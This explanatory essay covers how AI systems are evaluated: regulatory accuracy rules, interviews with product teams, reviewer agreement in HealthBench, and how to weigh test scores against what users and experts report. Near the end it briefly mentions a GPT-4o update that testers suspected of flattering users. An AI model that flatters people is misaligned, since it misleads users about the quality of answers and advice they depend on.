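NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations consult subject experts, users and affected communities when they assess a system, and check with experts that the system works as intended where people use it. Each organisation decides how much to consult based on its tolerance for risk.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but on accuracy it mainly requires disclosure. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*, systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be appropriately accurate, and their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges providers to state this information clearly and without misleading anyone.

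These rules do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the official technical standards are late and that only one, on quality management, has appeared.

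A developer's duty to disclose depends on which metrics count as relevant. If accuracy alone were enough, the developer of screening model A would not have to reveal its poor recall. A standard could prevent this by also requiring recall and precision.

### How product teams evaluate language models

Product teams have to combine the same kinds of evidence while working to a deadline. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who use existing language models to build products such as legal search tools, voice assistants for cars and a system that writes up clinical conversations, and identified ten practices.

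| Practice | People who described it |
|---|---|
| Informal checks | 12 |
| Feedback from users | 17 |
| Continuing work with subject experts | 15 |
| Automated tests | 13 |
| Turning broad qualities into specific criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics that are practical and easy to explain | 14 |
| Turning improvised methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Agreeing within the company on what to evaluate | 13 |
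| Documenting methods | 6 |
| Persuading the company to invest in evaluation | 10 |

In informal checks, which many interviewees called "vibe checks", people try out the product and notice what seems wrong. These checks can be methodical. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether the lines sounded like a real person when spoken aloud, and recorded marks in a spreadsheet. Another interviewee used informal checks to decide what to look for, then generated many more answers under different settings for users to rate. In the framework's terms, both were working out a definition of quality.

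van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are a necessary response to unpredictable systems and that researchers should help teams to do them better instead of trying to replace them. This is convincing for finding problems. It is less convincing for deciding whether a product is ready, because the people who built it may all miss the same thing. One team saw nothing wrong with its chatbot until a young Black woman told them it was patronising.

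The team believed her but did not know what to change. The problem could have been the instructions to the model, the personality they had given it, or the length of its replies. Of the 19 interviewees, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. Scores were no easier to act on than complaints, because a product may combine a search system, a prompt, a model and many settings, and a low score does not show which part caused it. When one interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if only half of an assistant's answers were grounded in the documents it had searched, and whether they would withdraw the product, nobody answered. Another said that companies release products anyway when problems emerge late.

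van der Maden and colleagues suggest planning the evaluation together with the product, so that for each component the team writes down its likeliest failure, how they would detect it and what they could adjust. They also recommend keeping a log of observations to discuss with experts, and changing one thing at a time. The last suggestion has a limit, since a fault that arises only from two settings together may survive every single change. With six components and two settings for each, there are already 64 combinations. The advice draws on what interviewees said had worked and on earlier research, and the researchers did not test it.

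### How reliable is qualitative coding?

Researchers turn interviews into findings by labelling passages by theme, which they call coding. Two members of van der Maden's team coded three interviews separately, compared their labels and revised them with colleagues through four versions. The two then divided the remaining interviews between them. The team says it settled differences by discussion but gives no rate of agreement, so a second team might well have counted 15 people with trouble using their results, or all 19. The finding that the trouble is common would probably still hold, but comparing the 12 people who described informal checks with the 13 who described automated tests would mean very little.

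Researchers who do measure agreement often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of reviewers agreed on 93.7% of the scoring criteria, yet kappa was close to zero. Both reviewers accepted nearly all the criteria, and two people who each approved 96.75% of criteria at random would also agree 93.7% of the time (0.9675² + 0.0325²). With so few criteria to reject, the reviewers had little chance to show more than chance agreement, so the low kappa doesn't show that they were careless. Adding some deliberately bad criteria would have made a better test.

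Physicians also disagree when what they are looking for is common. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether a response met a criterion. The physicians were split in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time, so kappa is a little under 0.4.

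Most of the variation in physicians' marks depended on the particular case, and only 2.4% came from differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a 15% chance to 31%. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Evaluators might therefore gain more by providing fuller cases than by replacing the harshest reviewers, though missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation.

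HealthBench's automated grader agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another. It could still be too lenient overall, like the AI judge that ranked freelance work accurately but passed far too much of it. Agreement also doesn't guarantee validity. If the definition of a safe discharge note omitted allergies, two pharmacists could apply it identically and both pass a potentially fatal note.

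### When a score and testimony conflict

Suppose the hospital improves its tool and finds no medicine errors in 200 new drafts, but nurses say they keep seeing dangerous ones. Both the test result and the nurses may be right. If a test of 200 cases finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by a common rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of cases. In a hospital that discharges 2,000 patients a month, that would allow up to 30 notes with medicine errors a month, so nurses could have seen five and still be consistent with the test.

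Wallach and colleagues' distinction between a definition and an instrument helps to locate the source of a conflict. The hospital could go through these questions in order:

1. Do the score and the nurses concern the same version of the tool and the same kind of patient? If the nurses work in surgery and the drafts came from other wards, the hospital should test surgical notes.
2. Do they concern the same quality? The nurses may mean that the medicine lists are correct but easy to misread. The score would then be right as far as it goes, and the definition would need to include clarity.
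3. Does the instrument work? Independent pharmacists can recheck the notes that worried the nurses, mixed with others chosen at random, without knowing which are which.

If measurements and accounts still conflict, which is better evidence depends on the claim. A single confirmed report proves that a failure can happen, but reports are a poor guide to how often it does, because people remember alarming cases and can't report errors they never noticed. A score estimates frequency, but only for failures that somebody thought to count. People know best whether they feel patronised, and a high accuracy score doesn't show otherwise. But a hundred satisfied patients should not outweigh one pharmacist who finds a wrong dose, because few patients could have spotted it.

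Users can also be happier with a system than experts are. One of van der Maden's interviewees described tests in which engineers saw an obvious bug but the user was delighted, because the assistant had done what the user wanted. The engineers' definition of correct behaviour was probably too narrow in those tests. The user's delight would not support that conclusion if the bug had deleted a file without the user noticing.

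If measurements and stakeholders' accounts conflict and nobody can resolve the conflict in time, there is reason to test the specific doubt before release, and to wait if the possible harm is serious. When OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, a short test for flattery might have shown whether they were right.

### Keeping consultation from being token

The interviewee whose colleagues had no plan for a bad score worried that the company would "just ignore it if we don't like it". Consultation is token if nothing people say could change the outcome. MedHELM's consultation was more than token, because the list of tasks changed after clinicians commented on it. But the clinicians did not decide how well a model must perform before a hospital uses it.

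Wallach and colleagues warn that people who had no part in the definition may feel excluded even if evaluators ask for their views later. By then, developers also have a reason to dismiss objections, because starting again would be expensive.

The hospital could avoid both problems by convening a panel of patients before it writes the definition and promising to act on a particular result. It might agree not to use the tool unless 80% of readers know when to seek help. In the first test only 150 of 200 (75%) did, so under the panel's requirement the hospital would not have used the tool, even if every medicine had been right. Afterwards the hospital could publish what the panel asked for, what the hospital changed, and why it refused the rest. It should also pay the panel, because otherwise it will hear mostly from people who can give up an afternoon without pay, and patients with several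 jobs or no childcare may be the ones who most need a clear note.

### Predicting results in use

The argument for combining measurements with stakeholders' accounts is mostly that each method misses something. There is less direct evidence that the combination predicts results in use better than scores alone. MedHELM compares models on tasks and does not follow patients. ARIA's pilot had people interact with the applications, but its example scores do not show which kind of test best predicted later harm or benefit. Van der Maden and colleagues recorded what people said about their own work, so they can't tell whether products with more thorough evaluations did better.

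The Oxford trial showed that exam scores were a poor predictor of how people fared with a medical chatbot. This justifies looking for a better predictor, but the researchers did not test whether interviews or expert review would have predicted better.

A direct test would need a few dozen products. Before each release, one team would use scores alone to forecast the results, and another would use scores together with interviews and expert review. For discharge notes, the result might be the share of patients who take a wrong medicine within 30 days. Both teams would need the same budget, so that the first could run larger and more realistic tests with the money the second spent on interviews and expert review.
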